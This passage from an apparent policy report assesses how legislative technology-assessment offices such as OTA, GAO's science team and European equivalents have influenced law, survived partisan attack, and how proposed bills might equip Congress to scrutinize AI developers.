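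Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* describes a field experiment in which Adam Zelizer personally briefed state legislators on pending bills. The briefings led more legislators to cosponsor those bills. They also affected legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed, so the information seems to have spread between colleagues. Cosponsoring a bill is a small commitment, so one briefing might have less effect on a difficult vote.

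Christian Fong, whose work is discussed in the same program, studied members of Congress who joined a new committee mid-term. Their usual cosponsors began to vote with them more often on that committee's issues. If members take their cue from a better informed ally, an office may only have to persuade two or three respected members in each party, provided their colleagues know they have studied the issue.

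Evidence on the European offices is weaker, and much of it consists of what users say. Caroline Kenny and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people in the UK Parliament for a study that the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) published in 2017. Such a study can show whether members and staff like to use research and what puts them off, but not which amendments would have been different without that research. People also rarely tell an interviewer that they ignore evidence. In Germany, the Bundestag publishes many reports by its technology office (the German TAB) as official papers. This shows that members accept the work, but they may not act on it.

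### Why the auditors' numbers look so much better

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has much more impressive figures. It reports that usually around three-quarters of its recommendations have been carried out within four years. In fiscal 2025, according to Williams Brown, its work produced $62.7 billion in financial benefits and 1,295 other improvements in government. The financial benefits come to about $77 for every dollar Congress appropriated to GAO.

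GAO calculates these benefits itself, but some of its cases are easy to follow. It recommended that Congress let the Social Security Administration share its full list of deaths with the Treasury, so that the government would stop paying dead people. In December 2020 Congress passed a law allowing this for three years. The Treasury found that the data had helped to identify, prevent or recover $109 million in payment errors in 2024, the first year of sharing. Congress has since made the sharing permanent. The law matches GAO's recommendation and another agency measured the result, which is better evidence than OTA's supporters offered for cholesterol or synthetic fuels.

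The total depends heavily on a few items. Better fraud controls in one pandemic loan program account for $16.6 billion, more than a quarter of the 2025 figure. GAO's work also contributed to a 2025 limit on how states use taxes on health care providers to finance Medicaid. The Congressional Budget Office expects the limit to save $191 billion over a decade, but Congress was looking for large savings in Medicaid and might have passed it without GAO's work.

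Little of this applies to technology assessments. An audit recommendation tells a named agency to take a specific action, so someone can later check whether it did. An assessment offers alternatives, some of which may conflict. If a report offers five ways to deal with a problem and Congress adopts one, an implementation rate of 20 percent would make a useful report look like a failure. A worse report that offered only one safe option, which Congress was going to adopt anyway, would score higher.

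The counts can also mislead. GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal 2025, but dividing the 1,295 improvements by that number wouldn't give a success rate, because many of the improvements came from advice given in earlier years. GAO also testified 46 times, and members and witnesses cited its work in more than 185 other hearings. Those figures show that people in Congress know and use GAO's work, but they don't measure how often it changed anyone's mind.

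A fairer measure for technology assessments would follow each policy option a study proposes for several years, recording whether it appeared in a bill, whether the bill's authors cited the study, and whether they could name another source for the idea. The lie detector study would do well on the first two and less well on the third. This would take an analyst a few days per report and would miss advice given by telephone, but it would be more informative than counting downloads or citations.

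### Advice that is salient, credible and legitimate

David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard found that scientific advice shapes decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice bears on a choice someone has to make and reaches them in time. Credible advice is technically sound. Advice is legitimate if the people affected think the advisers treated them fairly and considered their views.

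Advice can easily have some of these qualities without the others. A company's engineers may know more about its model than anyone else, so a briefing from them could be technically credible and arrive in time for a vote, but the company's critics would not consider it legitimate. A university study might satisfy both the company and its critics but appear a year too late.

The Federation of American Scientists applied this test to OTA in October 2026 and concluded that the office "earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience." It noted that too few members ever used OTA, and quoted a finding by Cash and colleagues that most efforts to improve one of the three qualities weaken the others. OTA's procedures fit that pattern quite well, since advisory panels and outside review made its reports sounder and fairer but also slower to produce.

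The word "never" goes too far, because OTA's work was plainly salient to some members at some times. The office received more requests than it could accept, and Houghton reported that at its busiest it testified to committees more than once a week. Blair's account of the Clean Air Act describes both sides of a committee asking for OTA's help while they were writing the law. The polygraph study was useful to one committee almost immediately and to another four years later.

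The disagreement is partly about who has to find the advice relevant. An office may need to reach only the dozen people drafting a law to change it, but it needs many more members to know it exists if it is to keep its budget. OTA's low profile among ordinary members later contributed to its closure. The Federation focuses on building an office that lasts, so it puts more weight on broad demand. The description "salient to some committees, some of the time" better fits the evidence on OTA's effect on legislation, though Lewallen's findings suggest that these times may have been fairly rare.

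Congressional staff do say they want this kind of help. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81 percent of senior staffers called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important," but only 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had. The first figure may overstate demand, since few aides would tell a pollster that expertise doesn't matter. Congress had also gone 21 years without funding OTA by then, so members evidently felt no urgency to fix the shortage their staff reported.

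### Whether any AI law came from this work

There is little public evidence that a legislature's technical office has shaped an AI law since 2023. No clause or amendment can yet be traced with confidence to GAO's science team, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), POST, Germany's TAB, or the European Parliament's technology unit (STOA).

In her testimony requesting money for GAO, Williams Brown describes about a dozen provisions in recent laws that drew on the office's work, on subjects from air traffic control to soldiers' food. None of them concerns AI, although GAO had every reason to mention its successes. She also says that the 2026 spending bills contained more than 30 provisions based on GAO's findings, but she doesn't describe them individually, so some may concern AI.

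The lack of a visible trace in legislation is only limited evidence that the offices have no effect, because some of their advice is private. GAO's staff have commented informally on at least one draft AI bill, and CRS answers many members' questions in confidence. These offices may have improved several AI bills, but outsiders can't tell how many, or whether the changes mattered.

Timing alone doesn't show that an office's work changed a law. In May 2025, 14 months after GAO's briefing on deepfakes, Congress required online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including images made with AI. GAO may have helped members understand the technology. But victims and their families had campaigned for the law, and members needed little technical advice to understand why a teenager would want fake nude pictures of herself removed.

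Some of the offices have had few opportunities to influence AI legislation. Britain has relied on existing laws rather than a general AI act, so POST had none to influence. The German TAB's ChatGPT study came out while European lawmakers were still negotiating the EU's AI Act, but it contained few policy options that they could turn into an amendment. STOA had the best chance of the three, because it advises the parliament that amended the Act. To show that STOA influenced the Act, someone would have to compare its studies with the amendments and ask the members who wrote the amendments where the ideas came from.

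In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, which published its report in June 2025. The group favored more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener amended his bill, SB 53, and said he was drawing on the report. All three ideas are in the law Newsom signed that September.

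Wiener had been working on AI safety legislation before the group reported, and Newsom had vetoed his previous bill, so he had a strong incentive to follow advice the governor had commissioned. It is therefore hard to say how much the report changed his views and how much it showed him what Newsom would sign. Either way, the advice addressed a choice lawmakers were making that summer and arrived while they could still change the text. But the experts worked for the governor, and the legislature benefited only because he published their report.

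## Partisan attack, independence and survival

When an office finds fault with a government department or a company, somebody has a reason to weaken that office. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. Since 2025 the House Appropriations Committee has voted twice for deep cuts to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A legislature that wants its own staff to check AI developers has to consider how their office would survive after it first reports something unwelcome.

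The most direct way for a majority to attack an office whose reports it dislikes is to stop funding it. A party can also capture an office by filling it with its own people, which leaves the other party little reason to read its reports. Whoever appoints the head can choose someone who avoids awkward inquiries. An office may also come to rely on the industry it studies for information or staff, and become reluctant to criticize it. Captured or dependent offices keep publishing, so outsiders may take years to notice the change.

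### OTA's first crisis

OTA nearly failed long before 1995. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the OTA Board's Republican vice chair had quit, and appropriators had cut the budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A *New York Times* columnist accused Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, of taking over the agency. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA.

The Board's even party split hadn't prevented any of this. It stopped either party from outvoting the other, but an aide who owed his job to one senator could still influence a study from within.

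The remedy was to keep Board members out of hiring and the selection of advisory panels, though they still approved the studies. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, made staying out of partisan fights a priority. OTA took most of a decade to earn both parties' trust, and by 1984 it could refuse the Pentagon's request to withdraw a paper on missile defense. But the reform may also have given politicians less of a personal stake in OTA's survival, because they no longer chose its staff or panels.

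### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, having promised to cut Congress's own spending, and their leaders soon proposed closing OTA. In June 1995 the House voted 228 to 201 for an amendment by Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired the OTA Board, to keep OTA's work going on about $15 million a year. Democrats held a little over 200 seats, so more than 20 Republicans must have voted with him. The Senate rejected a similar proposal 54 to 45, negotiators from the two chambers sided with the Senate, and OTA closed on 29 September.

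Many of OTA's admirers blame Republican hostility for its closure in 1995, but hostility better explains why few Republican leaders would miss the office than why they closed it that year. Conservatives had criticized OTA for years. The journalist Donald Lambro called it unnecessary in his 1980 book *Fat City*, and Warner's 1984 Heritage Foundation paper accused it of bias. Gibbons left in 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser, which probably added to Republicans' distrust. But Republicans had controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987, when the missile defense dispute was fresh, and OTA kept its funding.

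The timing fits a symbolic saving much better. OTA's $22 million was about 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself and its agencies, and roughly one dollar in every 70,000 of federal spending, far too little to balance the budget. But Republican leaders were about to ask for large cuts elsewhere and wanted to show that Congress had cut its own spending first. Closing one agency would show this more clearly than trimming ten. This doesn't explain why they chose OTA, however. Congress cut GAO by about a quarter over two years without closing it, and it largely spared the Congressional Research Service (CRS).

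Supporters of the closure argued that OTA duplicated advice Congress could get from GAO, CRS, the National Academies or universities. But Congress later paid GAO for a trial technology assessment, on biometrics and border security, which appeared in 2002, and GAO set up its science team (STAA) in 2019. Neither would have been needed if another body had already been doing OTA's job. Still, in 1995 the argument let members vote to close OTA without opposing expert advice in general.

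The Federation of American Scientists attributes OTA's closure to too few members using the office. Lewallen's finding that a few committees requested a large share of the reports supports this. Most requests came from committee chairs, and the Democratic chairs lost their posts in January 1995, so OTA lost many of its most frequent users just as it needed their support. By contrast, any member who voted to close CRS would have given up a service his own staff used.

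Low demand can't be the whole explanation either, since OTA had more requests than it could accept and 228 House members voted to keep its work going. Most likely, two of these causes combined: Republican leaders wanted a visible saving, and OTA was the easiest agency to cut because so few members would miss it. Hostility toward OTA made them more comfortable with that choice, and the claim of duplication helped them defend it.

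### The attempts to cut GAO's budget

GAO has a much broader base in Congress than OTA had, since it works for the leaders of more than 90 percent of standing committees. Its present trouble comes from its legal work. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has voted, and GAO reports violations to Congress. GAO has repeatedly found that the Trump administration broke this law.

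In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted 6 to 4, along party lines, to cut GAO's budget almost in half, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill*. The full committee approved the cut three days later. The bill would also have stopped GAO from suing under the 1974 law unless Congress specifically authorized it, according to Roll Call's *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025).

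| Fiscal year | GAO's request | House committee | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $933.9 million | $415.4 million, a cut of 49% | Congress enacted $811.9 million, the same as in 2025 |
| 2027 | $860.1 million | $611.9 million, a cut of 25% | Undecided on 5 December 2026; a Senate draft has $860 million |

David Valadao, who chaired the subcommittee, defended the 2025 bill as leading by example on spending. Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, called it retaliation. She had an obvious partisan interest, but some evidence supports her. The bill cut total legislative spending by only about 5 percent, so general thrift can't explain a 49 percent cut to one agency. A ban on lawsuits also saves very little money.

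Some conservatives objected too. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, argued in *Cutting Congress's Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake* that GAO saves far more than it costs. A commentary in The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, traced the lawsuit ban to Trump's complaints to the Speaker of the House and criticized the accompanying budget cut.

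Russell Vought, the White House budget director, says GAO has become "hyper partisan" and that its legal judgments depend on which party holds the White House. The administration also argues that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over the executive. Critics can point to 2021, when GAO found that President Biden's pause in building the border wall was a lawful delay. But in 2014 GAO found that President Obama's Defense Department had broken the law by exchanging five Guantánamo detainees for an American soldier without giving Congress the required notice. GAO has also been slow to use its power to sue over withheld money. It has done so only once since 1974, as the Project On Government Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, pointed out in a letter to appropriators, and that suit was against President Ford.

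The 2026 attempt was smaller but similar. On 20 May the House committee voted 34 to 28 for the cut, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight put the loss at 1,000 employees. It also described the lawsuit provision as limiting GAO's ability to sue for agency records, whereas Roll Call described a bar on suits under the 1974 law. The difference is important for AI because, if GAO couldn't sue for records, a federal testing agency could refuse to hand over a company's results and face little more than a critical letter. A ban on suits over withheld money would barely affect an inquiry into a developer.

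Heller (2026) reports in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that the Senate's Republican appropriators proposed in November to increase GAO's funding by nearly 6 percent and left out the lawsuit ban. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and Congress may extend it for some agencies. Since Democrats take control of Congress in January, the 25 percent cut now looks unlikely to become law.

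GAO has still lost staff, which Williams Brown blames mainly on a budget that has stayed at about $812 million for three years while pay and other costs rose. This freeze has shrunk the agency, though it attracts far less attention than a proposal to halve the budget.

### The fight over who runs GAO

The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, which protects the officeholder from any one president. It would protect a partisan officeholder just as well, because Congress can remove a Comptroller General only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specified causes.

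Gene Dodaro's term as head of GAO ended at the end of 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has been acting head since. On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy to Vought at the White House budget office, for the job. According to Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, no official of that rank had previously been nominated to lead GAO directly from the budget office, and the two bodies were in a legal dispute at the time.

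Ueland ran the Republican staff of the Senate Budget Committee for four years and was chief of staff to a Senate majority leader, so he knows what Congress needs from an auditor. He told senators that he wasn't there "as a plant" and said he had barely discussed the job with Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). Senator John Curtis, a Republican who had called him a partisan choice, decided to support him after receiving commitments about GAO's independence. Such commitments are weak protection when the job lasts until 2041, though Curtis said he would use his oversight powers to hold Ueland to them.

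Opponents doubt that Ueland could investigate people he has just worked with. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, said he couldn't imagine Ueland withstanding pressure from the people who had put him in the job, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (2026). More than 20 former inspectors general also opposed the nomination. Dayen objects in the left-leaning *American Prospect* that Ueland used to lobby for large companies, including a Chinese one (*A Trump Nominee's Deep Corporate Lobbying History*, 2026). A former lobbyist can run an audit agency honestly, but he would have to stay out of any inquiry into a past client.

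The other dispute is about how Republicans chose him. A 1980 law sets up a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties when the post falls vacant and requires it to recommend at least three people to the president. This time the commission never met. Democratic aides said Republican committee staff asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and wanted them by eight the next morning (Krawzak, 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*).

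Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the responsible Senate committee, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that last time the two parties simply sent President Obama separate lists. He is right about the lists, but the parties wrote them only after the commission had interviewed some 20 candidates and failed to agree. The old procedure is also slow. President Clinton's nominee, David Walker, took office more than two years after his predecessor left, though the procedure did produce a nominee who was on both parties' lists as well as Clinton's own. Walker now says that skipping the commission would damage the credibility of whoever gets the job.

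On 1 December the committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7, along party lines. Tillis refused to let Senate leaders include Ueland in a single vote on many nominees, and they left him out (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). The majority leader, John Thune, has acknowledged that it is difficult to find time for a separate vote (Anderson 2026, in the newsletter article *GAO Watchdog*). If the Senate doesn't hold one before it adjourns, the nomination goes back to the president. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has promised a bipartisan process under the next majority (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

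Something similar has already happened at the Library of Congress, which contains CRS. Trump fired the Librarian, Carla Hayden, in May 2025, and House appropriators then proposed cutting the library's budget by about 10 percent. Trump also removed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the library's Copyright Office, the day after it released a draft report questioning whether AI companies could always train on copyrighted work without permission. The timing doesn't prove that the report was the reason, but the head of any congressional office preparing a critical study of AI developers would probably remember her removal.

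### What this means for GAO's science team

Nobody in these disputes has complained about STAA, but it could suffer for findings about withheld money that its scientists had no part in.

In June 2025 Dodaro warned appropriators that the cut to $415.4 million would force out at least 2,200 people, or 63 percent of GAO's staff, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. He added that it would reverse Congress's direction to build up in-house expertise in science and technology. If STAA had shrunk in proportion, its staff would have fallen from 166 to about 61, not many more than the 49 it started with. If GAO lost 1,000 people under the 2026 bill, a proportional cut would leave STAA with about 116.

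A budget cut might well reduce GAO's technology work more than proportionally. Requests and legal mandates take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources, so a manager with too few people would probably first postpone the technology assessments that GAO initiates itself. Quick advice, such as help preparing questions for witnesses, is also vulnerable. Dodaro said that under the 2025 bill GAO would have to "stop all technical assistance," according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, which argues for a new OTA. GAO provided this assistance more than 1,100 times in 2024.

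STAA has no statute of its own. Dodaro created it by reorganizing GAO, and a successor could break it up the same way unless Congress first passes one of the bills that would protect it. A successor could also limit scrutiny without breaking up STAA, because the Comptroller General decides which studies GAO starts on its own initiative, whether to issue a subpoena, and whether to go to court for an agency's records. If the White House told a federal testing body to keep a developer's results from Congress, a Comptroller General who had recently worked at the White House could choose not to pursue them.

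Being part of GAO does give STAA some protection. Congress could close OTA in 1995 by deleting one line from a spending bill, whereas STAA is a small part of an agency that most committees need. STAA inherits GAO's opponents as well as its supporters, but so far the supporters have mostly prevailed.

### The partisan gap in using science

One party may use an office's work more than the other does, even if the office treats them equally. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang traced the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks since the mid-1990s. Committee documents were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research when Democrats controlled the committee. Left-leaning think tanks were around five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. The two sides also mostly cited different papers, and in a survey of people in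 politics, Republicans trusted scientists less than Democrats did.

A citation doesn't prove that anyone learned from the paper, since a committee can add footnotes to a decision it has already made. But the figures do point to a problem for a technical office, because if Democrats quote its reports more often, Republicans may conclude that it works for Democrats, however carefully it chose its reviewers. The study can't show whether OTA had kept the gap between the parties narrower, because the data start around the time OTA closed.

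Frontier AI may be an easier subject than most, at least for now. Members of both parties pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. An office that started work while both parties wanted answers would have some chance to earn their trust before AI became a partisan issue. AI could become one quickly if one party came to depend on the industry's donations or made regulating the industry a campaign promise.

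### Closures and survivors abroad

American party politics can't explain every closure. Denmark and Flanders both shut well-regarded offices within about a year of each other.

The Danish Board of Technology was famous for consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts and then wrote its own report. Other countries copied the method. A newly elected center-left government ended the board's public funding in its 2012 budget, and it carried on as a private non-profit foundation that had to find its own money. The Flemish Parliament's technology assessment institute also did much of its work with the public. Parliament abolished it from 2013, when governments across Europe were cutting spending. Both bodies were small, so neither decision could have saved much public money.

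| Office | Legal basis | Main users | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Act of Congress | Committee leaders | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Danish Board of Technology | Danish law | Parliament and the public | Lost its public funding in 2012; became a foundation |
| Flemish institute | Decree of the Flemish Parliament | Parliament and the public | Abolished from 2013 |
| POST | Decisions of both Houses | Members and select committees | Still open |
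| German TAB | The Bundestag's rules of procedure | Bundestag committees | Still open |

A founding law is evidently not enough to keep an office open. All three closed offices had one, while POST and the German TAB survive without one. France's OPECST has a founding law and has lasted a long time, so having one does no harm, but a later majority can repeal the law or stop funding the office. A statute would therefore not guarantee STAA's survival.

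Small size isn't enough either. POST is cheap, which must help, but the Danish and Flemish bodies were cheap too.

How much members take part in an office's work seems to matter more. A party that wanted to close the German TAB would be attacking work that its own rapporteur on the research committee had helped to shape. The Bundestag contracts a research institute in Karlsruhe to run the office, and has renewed the arrangement every time it came up since 1990. POST has no rapporteurs. It depends on being useful to the cross-party select committees, and has outlasted several changes of government. The Danish and Flemish offices directed much of their work at the public, which may have been good for democracy but meant that fewer politicians needed them.

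The offices that survived were all used regularly by ordinary members of more than one party. Five cases are too few to establish that this explains their survival, and OTA complicates the pattern because it closed even though its Board was evenly split between the parties. However, the Board gave only twelve members a share in the work.

Both offices also avoid confrontation, and neither has made a practice of telling parliament that a named company's claims are false. Their survival is therefore weak evidence about whether an office that did so would last. OTA's record is slightly more encouraging, since it stayed open for 11 years after refusing to withdraw the missile defense paper.

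### Borrowed staff and the people who pay them

A legislature that can't afford to hire technical staff can borrow them from outside organizations. TechCongress, an American non-profit that began placing fellows in 2016, puts engineers and other technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year. Foundations pay most of the cost of these placements. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The offices get help with AI for almost nothing, and some fellows stay on as permanent staff.

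Critics of Horizon object to its funding. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's fellows were working on AI policy in several influential Senate offices, and that its main funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in Anthropic. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress towards the risk of future catastrophe and away from existing harms, such as discrimination by automated systems. They also thought that rules aimed at catastrophe, particularly licensing, could protect the leading developers from smaller competitors.

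Horizon replied that it doesn't tell fellows what to think and that its funders have no say in where fellows work. Members of Congress also choose which fellows to accept and can ignore their advice. This is a fair answer to the charge that a billionaire was dictating policy, for which there is no good evidence. It is less convincing on selection, because a funder doesn't need to instruct anyone if the program mostly attracts applicants who already share the funder's worries. Congress may still be better informed with these fellows than without them, because the realistic alternative for many offices is a company's lobbyist.

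Funding from developers creates a more obvious conflict of interest. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for a group of AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Congress. The association said the companies did not influence the fellows' work. Even if every fellow behaved impeccably, a senator couldn't comfortably ask one to draft questions for OpenAI.

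Permanent staff can have conflicts of interest too. The people best able to check a developer's claims have often worked for one, and they may own shares worth more than they would earn in decades on a public salary. An office could make them sell, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and some good candidates would refuse. GAO's auditing standards already address this kind of conflict by keeping auditors away from bodies in which they have a financial interest. A former Anthropic engineer with shares could work on Google's claims only if the office were satisfied that a finding against Google wouldn't benefit her, which would be hard to establish in a market with so few leading developers.

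Fellows could follow similar rules. Their offices could publish who pays them and keep them off inquiries into their funders or any company in which those funders have invested. This would work for a committee with several advisers, but a member whose only AI expert is a fellow would have to choose between conflicted advice and none in those inquiries.

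## The designs now proposed and the alternatives to an in-house office

On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. A federal commission has drafted two other bills on technical advice for Congress. Some people would rather spend the money on committee staff, or have somebody outside Congress check AI developers. The designs differ in how they would handle access to companies' records, testing, speed, the number of members who use the advice, and survival, and none would solve all five problems.

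### The Congressional Office of Technology

Mark Takano, the bill's lead sponsor, wants the new office to give members "informed and unbiased feedback on legislation", according to Rep. Don Beyer's office in *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, as Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. It could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. It would coordinate with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) to avoid duplicating their work.

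Takano and the same three Democrats proposed a similar office in 2023, without a Republican partner. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), would have amended OTA's founding Act instead of replacing it. Any member of Congress could have requested a study. The OTA Board would have reviewed each request, and the office would have told the member how it reached its decision. Staff could have given briefings and helped with drafting without waiting for the Board.

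Letting every member request studies was the best idea in the 2023 bill, because so few members had a reason to defend OTA in 1995. But OTA received more requests than it could accept even when ordinary members couldn't make them. A small new office would have to refuse most members' requests and win their support with briefings instead.

The 2023 bill would also have required the office to do equal numbers of studies for each party's members, as far as practicable. This would have helped the office answer charges of partisanship, but it could have blocked good requests if one party asked for far fewer studies than the other. If Democrats made 30 requests and Republicans made four, strict equality would limit the office to eight studies and exclude 26 of the Democrats' requests, regardless of merit.

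The 2023 bill did not change OTA's subpoena power or its ban on operating laboratories. Neither Will's account of the new bill nor the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* mentions these provisions, so the sponsors have probably kept both. If so, the Board could subpoena a developer, but only with votes from both parties, and the office might have to hire a contractor for any serious testing.

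Two weeks is fast for a congressional office, since OTA's Board took about that long just to look over a finished report. A two-week turnaround would suit questions about draft laws. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), AI companies' lobbyists are circulating draft bills, one of which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. In two weeks, staff could tell members which past incidents would have met that threshold and whether any existing test can show that such a risk is imminent, but they couldn't evaluate a developer's new model.

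LegBranch's *Bring back the OTA?* argues that an agency designed in 1972 wouldn't suit today's Congress, partly because the OTA's reports often took years. The two-week rule addresses some of this objection, but it wouldn't speed up the long assessments that the Federation also expects the office to produce.

The one-year limit on borrowed experts is also too short for long assessments. The average OTA assessment took 18 months, according to Graves and Schuman, so an expert who arrived on the first day would leave before the end. An engineer on leave from a developer also has a job to return to, and so could hardly investigate that company or its rivals. Britain's science and technology department encourages similar year-long secondments from industry, according to Transformer. Such secondments make sense for explaining a technology, but a legislature needs permanent staff to scrutinize a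 company.

The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### A statute for GAO's science team

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft bill that would protect GAO's science team (STAA). A Comptroller General created the team, and a successor could break it up. The bill would require GAO to keep the team running, give its staff "complete research independence," and consult congressional committees before appointing its director. Any member could ask for a briefing, data or other help. At the start of each Congress, the team would have to tell every member which subjects it could analyze for them.

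These provisions would help STAA survive and reach more members, but a hostile Comptroller General could still choose its director and decline to issue a subpoena. The draft would also make GAO list STAA separately in its budget requests. Members could then see what they were paying for, though Congress closed OTA by deleting a budget line like that.

The draft authorizes $13.4 million a year for ten years but doesn't make clear whether this would add to STAA's existing budget or replace it. At GAO's 2026 appropriation of about $242,000 per employee, the money would pay for about 55 people, a third of the 166 STAA had in 2024. According to a summary by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, the bill aims to build on the team's existing work, so the drafters presumably mean the money to be extra. If appropriators took the figure as STAA's whole budget, they would shrink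 the team that the bill is supposed to protect. The summary also says the bill would "appropriate" the money, but an authorization only permits Congress to provide it later.

The draft gives STAA no new power over private companies. The first duty it lists for STAA is to help members evaluate technology assessments and recommendations that the president or an agency sends to Congress. A committee could use this provision to have STAA critically examine a federal testing body's report on a model, which may make it the draft's most useful provision for scrutinizing developers. The draft also lets GAO take on science fellows for up to two years and forbids them to disclose commercially valuable information, which might make a developer slightly more willing to talk to them.

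Graves and Schuman argued in 2020 for a statute of this kind together with a smaller new OTA. STAA would focus on federal programs and spending, while the new office would look further ahead at emerging technologies, free of GAO's bureaucracy and culture. This division suits most subjects but would be awkward for scrutinizing AI developers, because the auditors would be in one office and responsibility for emerging technology in the other.

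### A science adviser for Congress

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's second draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor with a small office. The adviser would answer questions from members and committees, help committees recruit experts in emerging technology, and keep a database of science fellows. A member who didn't know whether to call CRS or GAO could call the adviser, who would direct the question to the right office.

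This would help with speed and use but do little about access. Agencies would have to give the adviser information unless the law prohibited it, but companies would not have to. The draft gives the adviser no way to enforce a request, whereas GAO can sue.

The adviser would also be easy to remove. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who normally belong to their chamber's majority party, would appoint the adviser for five years. Either chamber could remove the adviser by passing a resolution, and might do so if the adviser embarrassed a popular company.

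The draft guards against one kind of capture by requiring the adviser to come from CRS or STAA, but its other protections are weaker. The office would hold monthly briefings "with contributions from leaders in technology industries," but the draft gives the companies' critics no matching role. The office could also accept unpaid staff, and the draft has no rule about who else might be paying them.

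Both drafts contain faulty cross-references. A clause meant to require congressional leaders to appoint the adviser within 90 days cites the paragraph on removing the adviser instead. The Tech FUTURES draft authorizes funding until a date specified in a subsection, but that subsection contains no date. The sponsor of either bill could easily fix these errors.

The idea of an adviser dates from at least 2019, when the National Academy of Public Administration proposed an office with the same name in a review that Congress had ordered. The review largely defeated that year's attempt to reopen OTA, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020). One of the reviewers' arguments against reopening OTA was that Congress had never agreed to do it, which is circular.

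### More experts on committees

Graves and Schuman want more senior science posts on committees and in members' own offices, whatever happens to OTA. Moran likewise urges Congress to "staff up."

A committee's own expert has a clear advantage over a separate office because the expert works for someone who can issue a subpoena. If a developer answers a question evasively, the expert can draft a demand for a particular test record that afternoon for the chair to sign. The expert also knows what the committee is about to vote on.

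However, committee staff are partisan appointees, and many leave when the chair changes. Republicans also promised to cut these posts in 1994, so the posts are no safer than OTA was. A single committee expert also can't run a serious evaluation of a model, and other committees may never see the expert's work.

Hiring twenty experts, one for each party on ten committees, would cost about $5 million a year, at $195,000 each plus 30 percent for benefits and office costs. Graves and Schuman think that if money is scarce, Congress would get the greatest return from technology assessment.

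### What a new office would cost

Estimates of the cost of a new OTA range from $6 million to about $100 million a year, mainly because they are for offices of different sizes. Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) asked appropriators for the lower amount to begin rebuilding the office in fiscal year 2026. A House committee approved the same amount for 2020 by voice vote, but the final law left it out. The new bill does not specify an amount.

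An earlier campaign to revive OTA was more open about the eventual cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* (2010) records that Representative Rush Holt asked for $2.5 million to restart the office and expected its budget to grow to around $35 million. In today's money, that is roughly $50 million, close to OTA's last budget of about $45 million.

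Graves considers even $45 million too low. He told Transformer that an equivalent office would cost closer to $100 million and would have to adapt to a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s. Serving more than 500 members costs more than serving a few dozen committee leaders, but the article gives no breakdown of his figure.

At GAO's average cost per employee, $6 million would pay for about 25 people, $45 million for 186 and $100 million for 413. At today's prices, $6 million would cover either four full OTA-style assessments a year, with nothing left for quick questions, or a 12-person testing team and very little else. That is enough to open an office, but probably not enough to satisfy both the members who want long studies and those who want a developer's claims checked.

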